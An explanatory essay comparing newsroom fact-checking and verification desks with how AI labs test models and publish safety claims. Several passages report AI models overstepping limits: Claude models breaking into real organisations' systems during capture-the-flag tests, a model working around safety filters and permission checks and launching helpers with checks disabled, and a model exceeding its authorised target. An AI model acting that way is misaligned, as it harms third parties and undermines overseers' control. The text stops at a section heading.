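# Newsroom verification desks and what AI labs can learn from them

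## What is a newsroom verification desk, and what do AI labs claim about safety?

A newsroom verification desk is a team of journalists who determine whether material from outside the organisation, such as a video or a leaked document, is what its source says it is. It is one of several ways news organisations check what they publish. AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, now also publish a lot that needs checking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, publish long documents on what harm their models could do and how well their safeguards work.

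In both trades, readers have to take most of this on trust. Someone who reads a magazine profile cannot call the subject's former colleagues, and someone who reads that a model refused to help with a weapon usually cannot rerun the test, especially on a version the lab never released. Both kinds of publisher also work to a deadline. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an OpenAI model before its launch. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. In both trades, a reader who catches one false claim has reason to doubt the publisher's other claims.

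### Four newsroom functions

People use the word "fact-checking" for jobs that differ in what the journalist checks, when, and on whose behalf.

In pre-publication fact-checking, someone other than the author checks every factual statement in a draft against its evidence. At magazines such as *The New Yorker* and *Der Spiegel*, staff fact-checkers do this. Many newspapers and news sites have no staff fact-checkers, and the reporter and editors share whatever checking there is. According to Dickey's *The Rise and Fall of Facts* (2019), publications have largely given up this step for online stories and rely on later corrections instead, because they can change a web page at any time.

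Dickey also retells an old anecdote about a profile of an Egyptian president. The correspondent wanted to show the president's modesty and left two blanks, one for the height of the wall around the palace where the president had chosen not to live, and one for the number of names in a *Who's Who* that omitted his. A checker in Cairo measured the wall, counted 38,522 names, and cabled the results from jail. But these numbers couldn't establish whether the president was modest, and Dickey warns that a perfectly checked article can "still be fundamentally wrong about its assumptions or conclusions".

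A verification desk checks material that the newsroom did not produce. The BBC's *Explaining the 'how'* introduced its new desk, BBC Verify, with the example of footage that appeared in May 2023 and seemed to show two drones crashing into a dome of the Kremlin. Journalists had to check both whether the video was genuine and whether the attack had happened, and they could not ask a colleague for notes on how the video was made. Specialists in open-source investigation, who work from publicly available images, maps and records, usually do this job. The BBC brought together about 60 journalists for it and promised to show audiences how they gathered evidence as well as what they found.

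BBC Verify's brief also includes fact-checking, data analysis and countering disinformation, so one team with one name does several of the jobs that this section separates. This is sensible for a newsroom, but it helps explain why outsiders confuse the jobs.

Most people now use "fact-checker" to mean someone who judges politicians' claims. A specialist reporter compares a public figure's statement with the evidence and publishes a judgement on it. Some news organisations have a team for this, and independent organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain specialise in it. The resulting article has its own sources and may contain its own mistakes. A magazine's fact-checker, by contrast, changes a draft before publication.

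Newsrooms review a published story for errors when a reader or the subject of the story complains, or when the reporter has doubts about it. At larger organisations, a standards editor often decides how to respond. This is a senior editor who is responsible for accuracy and ethics rules and works outside the team that produced the story. Elsewhere, the story's own editor decides. If the story was wrong, the newsroom usually publishes a correction, which is a dated notice of what the story got wrong and what is right.

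### How labs test a model, and where they publish the results

Most of what a lab publishes about safety is based on evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. One common type in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The testers set up a small network of computers, give the model a fictional scenario, and tell it that a piece of secret information, the "flag", is on another machine. The model has to break in and retrieve it by whatever method it can find. The testers calculate a success rate from many runs of many challenges. Other evaluations test conduct instead of skill. For example, testers send the model a batch of harmful requests and count the refusals.

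A result like this applies to a particular version of the model. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, "snapshots". The checkpoint tested may differ from the one released to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on, unless otherwise specified. Anthropic also uses "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards, for some tests.

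Even the checkpoint does not fully identify what the testers examined. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request, also with the filters off. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Within the same few weeks, GPT-6.2 Astra therefore rarely refused or always refused, depending on the variant.

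Testers can often also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. In a long task, the model alternates between reasoning and actions, such as running a command. This text is the obvious place to look for why a model did something, but it is not a complete record. In an assessment of its models' conduct in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic cautions that models do not always put into words everything that affects their behaviour.

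Labs publish the results mainly in system cards, which they issue with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, runs to more than 240 pages and covers weapons-related knowledge, hacking, harmful requests, the model's own conduct and a long series of ordinary capability tests. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and thanks outside testers for the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a similar range, including training data, use of the models inside the company, and biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, and it has a log of changes.

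A risk report is a periodic document with a wider scope, in which a lab argues how large the risks from its models are and why. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models at the time of publication and the measures meant to contain them. The system card for a new model then explains whether that model changes the conclusions of the most recent risk report, so a reader who has only the card doesn't have the full argument.

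Both documents refer to the lab's safety framework, its published rules on the tests and safeguards it requires at each level of capability. Anthropic's framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July 2026. One of its thresholds, CB-1, covers a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers a model that could replace the rare experts a team would otherwise need to make novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards. In it, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and limited Mythos 5.1,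 which has looser ones, to vetted users.

### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a lab's public statement about what its model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent, where harm is at stake. These claims come in four kinds, and a checker would need different evidence for each.

| Kind of claim | Typical wording | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "The model refused 198 of 200 requests" | A recount of the records, or a rerun on the same version |
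| Interpretation | "It believed it was in a simulation" | Evidence that another explanation fits the behaviour better |
| Forecast | "The risk is low" | Later events, though seldom a single one |
| Compliance statement | "We followed our framework" | A comparison of the rules with records of what staff did |

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the new model did so 0% of the time.

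Readers need to know how many attempts a figure like that is based on. If a model refuses 198 of 200 requests, the observed failure rate is 1%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If testers see no failures in *n* independent attempts, the upper limit on the true failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is about 10% for 30 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000. These estimates apply only to tasks like those in the test.

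An accurate test score can also leave a safety question unresolved. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns. It scored in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models from one another and its targets were simulated people.

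In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag evaluations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic explained that "Claude believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation". The wording of the instructions, the open connection and the break-ins are matters of record. The claim about belief is an interpretation, which Anthropic inferred from the chain of thought, where the models regularly described the real internet as simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn the explanation. It now holds that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made "such strong claims" about belief based on the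 models' own words.

Interpretations are easy to miss when they share a sentence with a number. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and in a few cases launching helper programs with the checks disabled. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model) and that the acts "were aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal". The percentage is a measurement, but the claim about the acts' aim is an interpretation that a recount would not test.

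Some of the safety claims AI labs make are forecasts. Anthropic concluded in the Opus 4.8 card that catastrophic risks from releasing the model "remain low given our current mitigations". By September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, as "low rather than very low". The change came from the August 2026 risk report. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company gave the recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason.

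A forecast that a risk is "low" or "very low" is hard to prove wrong. A year without a disaster would fit both labels equally well, and one disaster would not strictly refute either, because improbable things do happen. A checker can examine the reasoning and evidence behind the label. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low. He describes the company's assessments in these risk categories as "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a large amount of data and then people make a judgement. He thinks the decisions are good most of the time.

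**Compliance statements** concern the lab's own conduct. Anthropic introduced its February 2026 risk report as "part of our implementation of version 3" of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the Opus 4.8 card, it writes that for updates between risk reports, "we generally adhere to the same internal processes" as for the reports themselves. Anyone can read the policy, but checking whether staff followed it requires internal records. The word "generally" also allows for exceptions that readers cannot identify.

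The rules also change. Under version 3.1 of the policy, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help capable groups make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under version 3.3, a model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the human experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic regards this as a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold hold under either wording. It published the card for Claude Opus 4.7 under the old text and the one for Opus 4.8 under the new, so anyone checking whether the company kept to its framework must first find out which version was in force.

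## How do magazines check a story before publication?

Pre-publication fact-checking is about a century old. It started in New York, and the largest known department grew up in Hamburg, at *Der Spiegel*.

### How the job began

In 1913 Ralph Pulitzer, the publisher of the New York *World*, and Isaac White opened a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play at the newspaper. Its staff handled complaints and recorded who had made each mistake so that they could catch repeat offenders. As Dickey points out, they worked mostly after publication, exposing deliberate fakes and printing apologies.

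*Time* hired people to check articles before they went to the printer. Fabry (2017), in *Here’s How the First Fact-Checkers Were Able to Do Their Jobs*, traces the job to Nancy Ford, who joined the new magazine as a secretarial assistant in early 1923. At first she marked and clipped newspaper articles for the writers, but soon she also checked names, dates and basic facts in finished articles, often by phoning the information desk of the New York Public Library. She left after several gruelling months, but by the end of the year *Time* had three researchers, all women, who had to challenge male writers and editors.

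A 1927 memo by Briton Hadden, a co-founder of Time, set out how the magazine's checkers should work. The checker put a colored dot over each word. Red meant she had confirmed it in an authoritative source such as a reference book, black meant her source was a newspaper, and green meant the word was uncheckable or she was relying on the author. Anyone reading the page later could see how well each word was supported. The staff also kept every version of the story, with all the material used to check it, for more than a year.

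When a mistake got through, *Time* blamed the checker in its weekly error reports, though she earned less than the man who had written the piece. This gave her much more reason to be careful than he had.

*The New Yorker*, first published in 1925, began checking rigorously in 1927, after it printed a profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay with so many errors that her mother threatened to sue for libel. Peter Canby, who took over the checking department in 1994, described its method in a 2010 conference talk, which the German journalists' association Netzwerk Recherche published in *Fact-Checking*. He said that researchers at *Time* and *Newsweek* helped reporters put stories together and sometimes did interviews, while a *New Yorker* checker receives a completed manuscript and checks it piece by piece. Canby prefers to keep checkers out of the earlier work because writers want an almost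 unlimited amount of help, which would leave checkers no time to check.

### From the writer's notebook to the final proof

Weiß (2010), in *Fact-Checking in deutschen Printredaktionen*, interviewed ten full-time checkers at nine German publications and found that they followed the same core procedure, though the details varied. American checkers describe much the same sequence.

Checking begins when the writer hands over the evidence. *The New Yorker* asks for newspaper clippings, websites, telephone numbers, notebooks, recordings and transcripts. The German weekly *stern* requires a version of the text annotated with sources. Jonathan Blitzer, a *New Yorker* writer who started as a checker, explained what this material can reveal in *How fact-checking and reporting mix* (2020), a *Columbia Journalism Review* panel discussion. He had assumed that anyone describing a drug chase in Mexico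 must have been there. The files showed him, as the finished text could not, that writers pieced such scenes together from, say, a YouTube clip, part of an interview with an official and a photograph of the street.

The checker then reads the draft and underlines everything that can be checked, usually a lot of it. Fergus McIntosh of *The New Yorker* starts by identifying everyone in the piece, since some of them will be hard to reach. Several of Weiß's interviewees distrusted their own memories as much as anyone else's, and some tried to work as if they knew nothing about the subject.

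The checker next looks for evidence, if possible from better sources than the writer's. *Der Spiegel*'s contribution to the conference volume gives an example. A writer had stated, based on a newspaper article, that coffee was the world's second-largest commodity market after oil. The checker, Klaus Falkenberg, found 29 more articles in the magazine's archive with the same claim, none of which gave a source. Wikipedia disputed the claim and cited a trade-journal article, which pointed to three international organisations. Falkenberg checked their figures and found that trade in raw coffee was worth $13.6 billion in 2007, less than trade in wheat, soya, wine, maize or chicken. (The write-up ranks coffee fifth, although it lists five products ahead of it.) He then checked whether the claim held for futures trading, but coffee contracts ranked eighteenth, so the sentence was cut. The search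 took 20 minutes.

Falkenberg was not satisfied with finding 29 articles that agreed. Journalists copy from one another, so all 29 could easily have repeated one mistake. Hauke Janssen, who headed *Der Spiegel*'s checking department, therefore asks in *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting* for sources that are independent of each other, and for the original study or company accounts rather than a press release.

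*New Yorker* checkers also call the writer's sources. They go over the substance of a quotation but do not read out the words, unless the source has a right to approve them. Sources often use the call to try to take back what they told the reporter. A checker who has read the notes or heard the recording can invite the source to correct factual mistakes but refuse to reopen the interview. Canby concedes that this is not easy for a 26-year-old recruit when an under-secretary of defence is trying to intimidate her.

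German practice is different. At *stern*, the person quoted usually approves the quotation, which protects against misquotation but also lets a politician soften a remark. Under *Der Spiegel*'s guidelines, a checker needs the author's permission to contact a source who is also the subject of the article, though Janssen adds that checkers often do speak to sources.

*The New Yorker* also wants to hear from anyone whose actions it describes. This gets complicated with investigative pieces. A first draft by Seymour Hersh, the magazine's best-known investigative reporter, might arrive on Monday and keep changing until it went to press on Friday. The checkers would wait until they had a complete list of questions, cut it to nine or ten, and send it to the Pentagon or the CIA. One defence official replied by accusing Hersh and the magazine of "journalistic fraud". Canby's staff went back to their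 sources when they received such letters, and the magazine always printed at least one strong denial.

Finally, the checker and the writer go through the open questions together. At *stern*, if they cannot agree, the head of the writer's section joins them. The checkers can also argue against publishing a story whose main claims are false or impossible to verify, but they very rarely do, because editors have nearly always dropped such stories by then. Speakers at the 2010 conference also counted the in-house lawyer as part of the team. At *Der Spiegel*, the checker ticks the corrections that the editors accept and marks the others "n. ü.", short for *nicht übernommen* (not adopted). The manuscript therefore shows which corrections the editors rejected, but the mark alone does not explain why.

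Checkers then compare later versions of the text with their corrected copy, because editors may introduce new mistakes. They also archive the manuscript with the source material. At *stern*, the author and the checker share responsibility for errors, while at *Der Spiegel* the checking department takes responsibility for the accuracy of any article it has verified.

### Opinions, inferences and unnamed sources

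No reference book can confirm much of what a magazine article says. In practice, checkers do more than check facts, though several speakers at the conference held that facts are all they can check and that interpretations and opinions are a problem for them. Patricia Divver, who ran *Time*'s research department in the early 1940s, taught her staff to ask whether the separate facts, each correct, made sense together. McIntosh similarly points out that a writer can describe a real event in a way that misleads readers about it.

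Dickey retells a story from the management consultant Peter Drucker about a *Time* checker who asked what kind of dog he owned. Drucker had a lame, half-blind old beagle, but he told her it was a "hunting dog", and she wrote that down. The writer turned it into a ferocious German Shepherd. Drucker concluded that the writer did not understand the facts and the checker did not understand the story.

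Statements about what someone thought or felt need particular care, according to McIntosh. Jiayang Fan, another checker who became a staff writer, once wrote that a sense of malaise had come over her during an interview, and her checker asked whether she had documentation for that. The question is fair when a writer describes someone else's mood or an AI lab tells readers what its model believed, though it sounds absurd when the writer is describing her own mood.

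After a reporter has interviewed an unnamed source, *The New Yorker*'s checkers speak to the source too. Five or six people at the magazine may know who the source is, but Canby said that of these only the checkers talk to him and cross-examine him. They want to know whether he is using the magazine to pursue a vendetta, whether his account fits with other information, and whether anyone will confirm it on the record. They also negotiate with him over how the article can describe him without giving him away. Reporters do not always welcome this. Blitzer described how awkward it is to tell a nervous source, after months of persuasion, that a stranger will be calling to go over the most sensitive details. Canby regards it as a problem when a writer asks the checkers not to call someone because the person is too frightened.

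Sometimes the reporter is the only witness. *Time*'s checkers marked such cases with a green dot. *Der Spiegel*'s *Der Fall Relotius* (2019) records that one of the magazine's checkers received a warning in 2018 about a story by Claas Relotius, who turned out to have been inventing material for years. The checker replied that he did normal text verification and otherwise had to believe the author.

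The fact-checkers Weiß interviewed tended to reject the word "truth" as too big, and accepted a statement as correct if it was unlikely to provoke contradiction. This standard works well where readers know the subject. When *The New Yorker* once ran a cartoon of two penguins in a living room who preferred to be called "Arctic Americans", readers sent angry letters pointing out that penguins live in the Antarctic. The standard is much weaker for accounts of private conversations, because readers can't contradict them.

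### *Der Spiegel*'s documentation department

*Der Spiegel*'s checkers began as archivists. In the magazine's early days, an article wrongly placed the port of Basra on the Red Sea. Neither the newsroom nor the archive owned an atlas, so the archivist Maria Rank brought hers from home. Rules from 1949 already required every fact to be right, but checking became a regular part of the archive's work only after 1955. That year, Rank pointed out a mistake in a printed story, and the founder, Rudolf Augstein, told her to check beforehand next time.

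The department's sections now mirror the magazine's editorial desks. Its staff specialize in fields such as physics, law, economics and Islamic studies, and many have doctorates. CJR's *Inside the World's Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010) reported that the checker for medical stories was a former doctor. The checkers use an archive that takes in some 60,000 articles a week from more than 300 sources, along with studies, speeches and official files.

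Unlike their counterparts at *The New Yorker*, these specialists also do research for the writers, roughly from Monday to Wednesday, and then check the articles on Thursday and Friday. Someone at the 2010 conference asked whether this was a conflict of interest. Axel Pult, the department's deputy head, told CJR that it would be one if people checked their own writing, but that authors find plenty of the material themselves and it helps to know some of the sources in advance. His answer is reasonable for material the author found, but less convincing for material the checker found, since checkers are less likely to doubt sources they recommended. The eight checkers at *stern* avoided this problem because they did no research for writers.

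A separate group checks the pictures, about 250 per issue. Between 20 and 30 need further research, and two or three usually have to be replaced. One undated photograph showed Mohammed Atta, later one of the September 11 hijackers, sitting in a beach chair next to a Sunday newspaper. The date on the paper was illegible, but the checkers could read a football score of 3:4. They searched the German football association's records, found that Schalke had lost 3:4 to Wattenscheid on 15 August 1992, and confirmed the date by comparing the headlines with the publisher's archive.

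In 2008 a student at the University of Hamburg counted all the changes the department had made to one issue of the magazine and found 1,153. Two published accounts of the student's thesis break these down differently. The German account, in the conference volume, lists 559 errors and 400 imprecise passages, which leaves 194 changes for spelling and style. Janssen's English article lists 449 errors and the same 400 imprecise passages, which would leave 304. The English figure is probably a slip, because a report on his conference talk mentions more than 550 errors. In either version, about three quarters or more of the changes concerned the articles' content.

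The thesis also graded the changes of content by importance. More than 85% of them were relevant or very relevant, but this was the checkers' opinion of their own work. The editors' response is a more independent test. They accepted just under three quarters of the proposals as they stood and another 15% in substance, and rejected one in eight. Even so, an editor may accept a trivial correction as readily as an important one. (These percentages refer to about 1,400 proposals, a total that the German account does not reconcile with the 1,153.)

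The thesis shows that checkers at a well-staffed magazine caught hundreds of factual mistakes in copy that experienced writers submitted in a single week, but it cannot show how many they missed. By the 1980s, *Time*'s staff were checking about 2.5 million words a year, and the magazine published around 250 errors, or one in every 10,000 words. Most were in details such as titles and dates. But these were presumably the errors that somebody noticed, and mistakes in titles are easier to notice than mistakes in explanations.

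The Hamburg count also comes from a printed weekly, and checkers have much less time online. Detel (2009) reported in *Besserwisser von Beruf* that *Der Spiegel* checked every article in the magazine but only a small share of those on its website. According to Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team*, by 2017 the team sometimes had about 30 minutes before an online article appeared. In those cases it prioritized dates, names, quotations and the trustworthiness of the sources. These priorities are sensible, but the coffee claim contained no date, name or quotation, and checking it took 20 of those 30 minutes.

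### What checking costs, and why magazines cut it

Few publications do this, probably because checking one sentence can take 20 minutes. When researchers surveyed 259 German newsrooms in 2006, only six had a department that checked articles for accuracy. *Der Spiegel* had 70 fact-checkers in 2010, or about 80 full-time jobs including archive staff, and still had a team of 70 in 2017. A more recent but undated profile of the magazine puts the number at around 60. *The New Yorker* had 16 fact-checkers in 2010, including Canby, and together they spoke nine foreign languages fluently.

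Pult called his department "financially significant" and defended the expense as a way of building readers' loyalty. He also admitted that *Der Spiegel* could afford the department because the magazine had been very profitable for many years, and he wondered what would happen when there was less money.

In the autumn of 1996 the American magazine *Newsweek* offered its fact-checkers a choice between a buyout and a new job as "reporter-researchers", who would report as well as check parts of stories. *Time* also cut back that year and began to rely on authors to check some of their own work. The journalism institute Poynter (2012) published both magazines' explanations. *Newsweek*'s assistant managing editor denied that the budget was the reason, and said the former checkers were happier and the magazine now had more reporters. *Time*'s chief of reporters, Marta Dorion, called her magazine's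 decision "entirely budgetary".

Within months, Dorion also acknowledged that *Time* had made some bad errors that the old system would have prevented. In May 1997, a *Newsweek* special issue on children told parents that five-month-old babies could safely feed themselves zwieback and chunks of raw carrot, on which they could have choked. The company recalled several hundred thousand copies. Craig Silverman, who wrote the Poynter article, treats the *Newsweek* error as a consequence of dropping the checkers. He may well be right, but a copy editor working on two articles at once had introduced the mistake, so a checker would have caught it only by rereading the text after it was edited, as *Der Spiegel*'s checkers do.

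It is hard to find better evidence than such cases. In the conference volume, Weiß lists questions that nobody had properly answered, including what happens to a magazine's content when it stops checking and whether writers become careless because they know a checker will review their work.

By 2012 *Newsweek* relied on its writers to submit accurate material, while *Vanity Fair*, *Esquire* and *Wired* were among the magazines that still checked rigorously. Silverman's article on the subject needed a correction because it reprinted a passage from his book on media errors, first published in 2007, which said that *Time* had closed its research department. *Time* had kept the department, with full-time fact-checkers, and Silverman acknowledged that he had not verified the passage again before posting it.

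## How do newsrooms verify outside material, and what can provenance records prove?

A magazine fact-checker starts with the writer's notebooks and phone numbers, but a verification desk may have only a video from an anonymous account. Newsrooms have spent about twenty years developing ways to work out who filmed such material, where and when. More recently, camera makers and software companies have begun attaching signed records to files to provide some of this information.

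### From the UGC Hub to BBC Verify

In 2005 the BBC set up the User-Generated Content (UGC) Hub to sort through material from the public that many teams had been handling. Nieman Reports' *Truth in the Age of Social Media* describes the Hub in 2012, when it had 20 staff and received about 3,000 contributions a day. By then people were posting their pictures on Twitter, YouTube and Facebook instead of emailing them to the BBC, so the staff spent more time searching for material. They had ordinary journalism backgrounds, and Trushar Barot, an assistant editor, said people were surprised to find they were "not a very high-tech, CSI-type of team".

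Chris Hamilton, the BBC's social media editor, was already asking whether this work needed specialists, since correspondents and producers were learning to do it themselves. He thought the Hub might shrink as software took over some of the steps. The BBC instead created a larger operation, BBC Verify, with 60 journalists. Maher (2023), in *BBC unveils Verify team of 60 journalists*, reported that it combined existing teams that did open-source investigation, fact-checking and verification, including a disinformation team from BBC Monitoring, which follows media around the world. BBC Verify was therefore mostly a reorganisation. Deborah Turness, then the head of BBC News, said that the BBC did plenty of this work already but "the audience doesn't actually know it because they don't see it".

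On 2 June 2025 the BBC launched Verify Live, a running blog of what the team was checking that day. In *Introducing BBC Verify Live*, Turness (2025) called the format experimental. A summary of the first day, archived by the monitoring group Airwars, mentions reported killings near an aid centre in Gaza, Ukrainian drone strikes on Russia, and events at Westminster.

The blog lasted less than a year. In May 2026 The Spectator's *BBC Verify's greatest hits* cited a report in *The Times* that Verify's executive editor had told staff the blog, on pause for some weeks, would not restart. The Spectator's article, which is hostile to Verify, also cites one journalist's count that the BBC had corrected, clarified or withdrawn 12 of Verify's first 200 stories. Verify had critics inside the BBC too. UnHerd, an opinion site, said it embodied "a generational divide between older and younger staff".

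The team kept working after the blog ended, and in spring 2026 the BBC was still publishing Verify's checks on subjects such as the size of Britain's armed forces. The team's current size is less clear. *BBC Verify largely factchecks international stories* (Cushion and Ritchie, 2025) put it at more than 60 journalists, but in June 2026 the BBC announced 200 job losses in its news division (BBC, 2026). Its list of proposals names several programmes but not Verify. In October, BBC News proposed closing just over 100 more roles (Katz, 2026, *BBC News Proposes Cutting More Than 100 Jobs*).

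Other organisations do similar work. *The New York Times* has a Visual Investigations team, and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) has digital investigators in many countries. Bellingcat, a non-profit group founded in 2014, specialises in open-source investigation and has trained many journalists in it.

### How a desk checks a video

One morning in April 2012, Barot had to decide whether the BBC could trust an anonymous YouTube video that people were discussing on Twitter. It showed soldiers shovelling sand over a man until his head disappeared. The Hub's golden rule was to phone whoever had posted the material, but nobody knew who had posted this video. By 9:20 Barot had emailed it to a Syrian colleague at BBC Monitoring.

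The colleague replied at 10:12 that the soldiers' accents were Alawite, which fitted, because Syria's rulers and many of its soldiers came from that community. Some of the men wore sneakers, which might look suspicious to an outsider but was common in some Syrian units. But the colleague could not understand how the victim's voice stayed so clear while sand covered his face, unless he was wearing a microphone. Barot had noticed this too, and also that the video stopped a few seconds after the head went under, which would suit an actor holding his breath. Within ten minutes he had warned colleagues around the BBC that the Hub had reservations.

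Neither observation proved that the scene was staged, but Barot needed only reasonable doubt to keep the video off the air. The BBC would have needed much more evidence to publish a story calling the video a fake.

If they have more time, or if a video passes these first tests, journalists look for the earliest copy. People often attach old pictures to new events, and an earlier copy with a different caption reveals this. Search tools such as TinEye find images similar to one the user supplies, and journalists can search for a video using still frames from it. After Osama bin Laden's death in 2011, Barot used TinEye to check a picture that supposedly showed bin Laden's corpse. He found the original photograph, which showed a different dead man. Somebody had edited bin Laden's features onto the man's face.

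The Hub sometimes failed to trace a picture to its origin. On 27 May 2012, as news broke of a massacre in Houla, Syria, its staff found a photograph on Twitter of shrouded bodies in rows. They tracked down the person who had first posted it there, asked where it came from, and published it on the BBC website with a note that the BBC could not independently verify it. The photographer Marco Di Lauro then recognised it as one he had taken in Iraq in 2003. The BBC removed it after 90 minutes, and few readers accepted the disclaimer as an excuse. The staff had contacted the source, as their rule required, but the first person to post a picture on Twitter may not have taken it. Hamilton admitted that they should have made more checks and delayed publication.

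When journalists reach the person who filmed a scene, they can ask for the original file and anything else the person shot there. Hub veterans also considered how the person reacted, since real witnesses are usually eager to talk, unless they are activists hiding from a dictatorship. If nobody answers, journalists can investigate in other ways. *The BBC's best practices for verifying user-generated content* (Looney, 2018) describes how Hub staff looked for the uploader's other social media accounts and examined the technical data that cameras store in image files. That data can be a useful lead, but anyone with the right software can edit it.

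The picture itself often contains better evidence. In July 2018 a video circulated of soldiers leading two women and two children down a dirt track and shooting them, and Cameroon's government dismissed it as fake. *Anatomy of a Killing*, a film by the investigations unit BBC Africa Eye, explains how the unit's journalists located and dated the killings. They matched the outline of a mountain ridge in the background to satellite-based terrain images, which placed the track near the town of Zelevet in northern Cameroon. They then matched individual buildings and trees. Older satellite photographs showed when one of the buildings was standing, which put the killings between late 2014 and early 2016. The soldiers' shadows narrowed the date to between 20 March and 5 April 2015.

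If an upright object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* on level ground, the sun's angle above the horizon, *e*, satisfies tan *e* = *h*/*s*. For example, if a two-metre post casts a two-metre shadow, the sun is at 45 degrees. Once journalists know the place, they can work out on which days and at what times the sun stood at that angle, and use the shadow's direction to tell morning from afternoon. But the sun takes almost the same path on 20 April as on 23 August, and repeats it every year, so shadows alone could not have shown that the Houla photograph was nine years old. The Africa Eye team needed satellite photographs to find the right year before they could use shadows to find the right fortnight. Weather records can rule out more dates, such as days of heavy rain if the video shows dry ground.

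After checking material, the desk has to tell colleagues how sure it is. When the Hub could not reach the makers of a video from Syria, it used a standard warning to tell colleagues that it was confident the footage was genuine but could not be certain, and that they had to tell the audience so. Like the coloured dots at *Time*, the warning conveyed how strong the evidence was. The Houla photograph also had a disclaimer, but a disclaimer can't make up for inadequate checking, and the BBC had not checked the photograph enough to justify using it.

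BBC Verify also publishes its reasoning, including unfinished work. Cushion and Ritchie examined the claims in Verify Live's posts from 3 to 27 June 2025. The team upheld 23% of them, partly upheld 13% and challenged 22%. It added context to 12%, was still checking another 10% when it posted, and gave no clear judgement on the remaining fifth. A newspaper would normally leave out claims it could not settle. Readers of the blog therefore saw more accurately how often checking is inconclusive, but they also saw many claims that might turn out to be false.

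### How Content Credentials work

AI-generated pictures are harder to verify because they may have no earlier copy to find and no real place to match. They are also becoming more common. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, suspected AI use in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025 (*Annual Review 2025*, 2025).

Content Credentials let honest photographers and publishers attach evidence of where a file came from, rather than leaving journalists to detect fakes. The technical standard, C2PA, is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology companies and news organisations that includes the BBC. Lindsay McCoy, Verify's executive editor, described C2PA as "watermarking" to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). This is a common simplification.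 A watermark is a hidden pattern in the image itself, whereas a Content Credential is a separate record, normally stored in the same file.

The standard calls this record a manifest. It contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time of capture or a list of edits. One assertion ties the manifest to the picture through a hash, a short string that software calculates from the file's contents (excluding the manifest itself). Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

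The camera or editing program then gathers the hashes of all the assertions into one summary and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. To show whose key it is, the signer includes a certificate in which another organisation confirms the owner. A higher authority may have certified that organisation, and the chain continues up to an authority that the checking software already trusts.

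To check a photograph, the software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It verifies the signature, follows the chain of certificates, and should also check whether the issuer has revoked any of them. If someone crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest and keeps the old one, so a picture editor can trace the history back to the camera.

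A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key signed these statements about this file, and that nobody has changed either since. Whether the statements are true depends on the signer. If Di Lauro's camera had signed his photograph in 2003, and the record had survived copying, the BBC could have seen that the picture was nine years older than the massacre. But credentials could not have shown whether the burial of the man in the sand was staged, because a certified camera would also have produced a valid signature for a scene performed by actors. Similarly, a signed record of a model test could show that nobody had altered the results, but not that the test was any good.

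### The Nikon failure and the missing records

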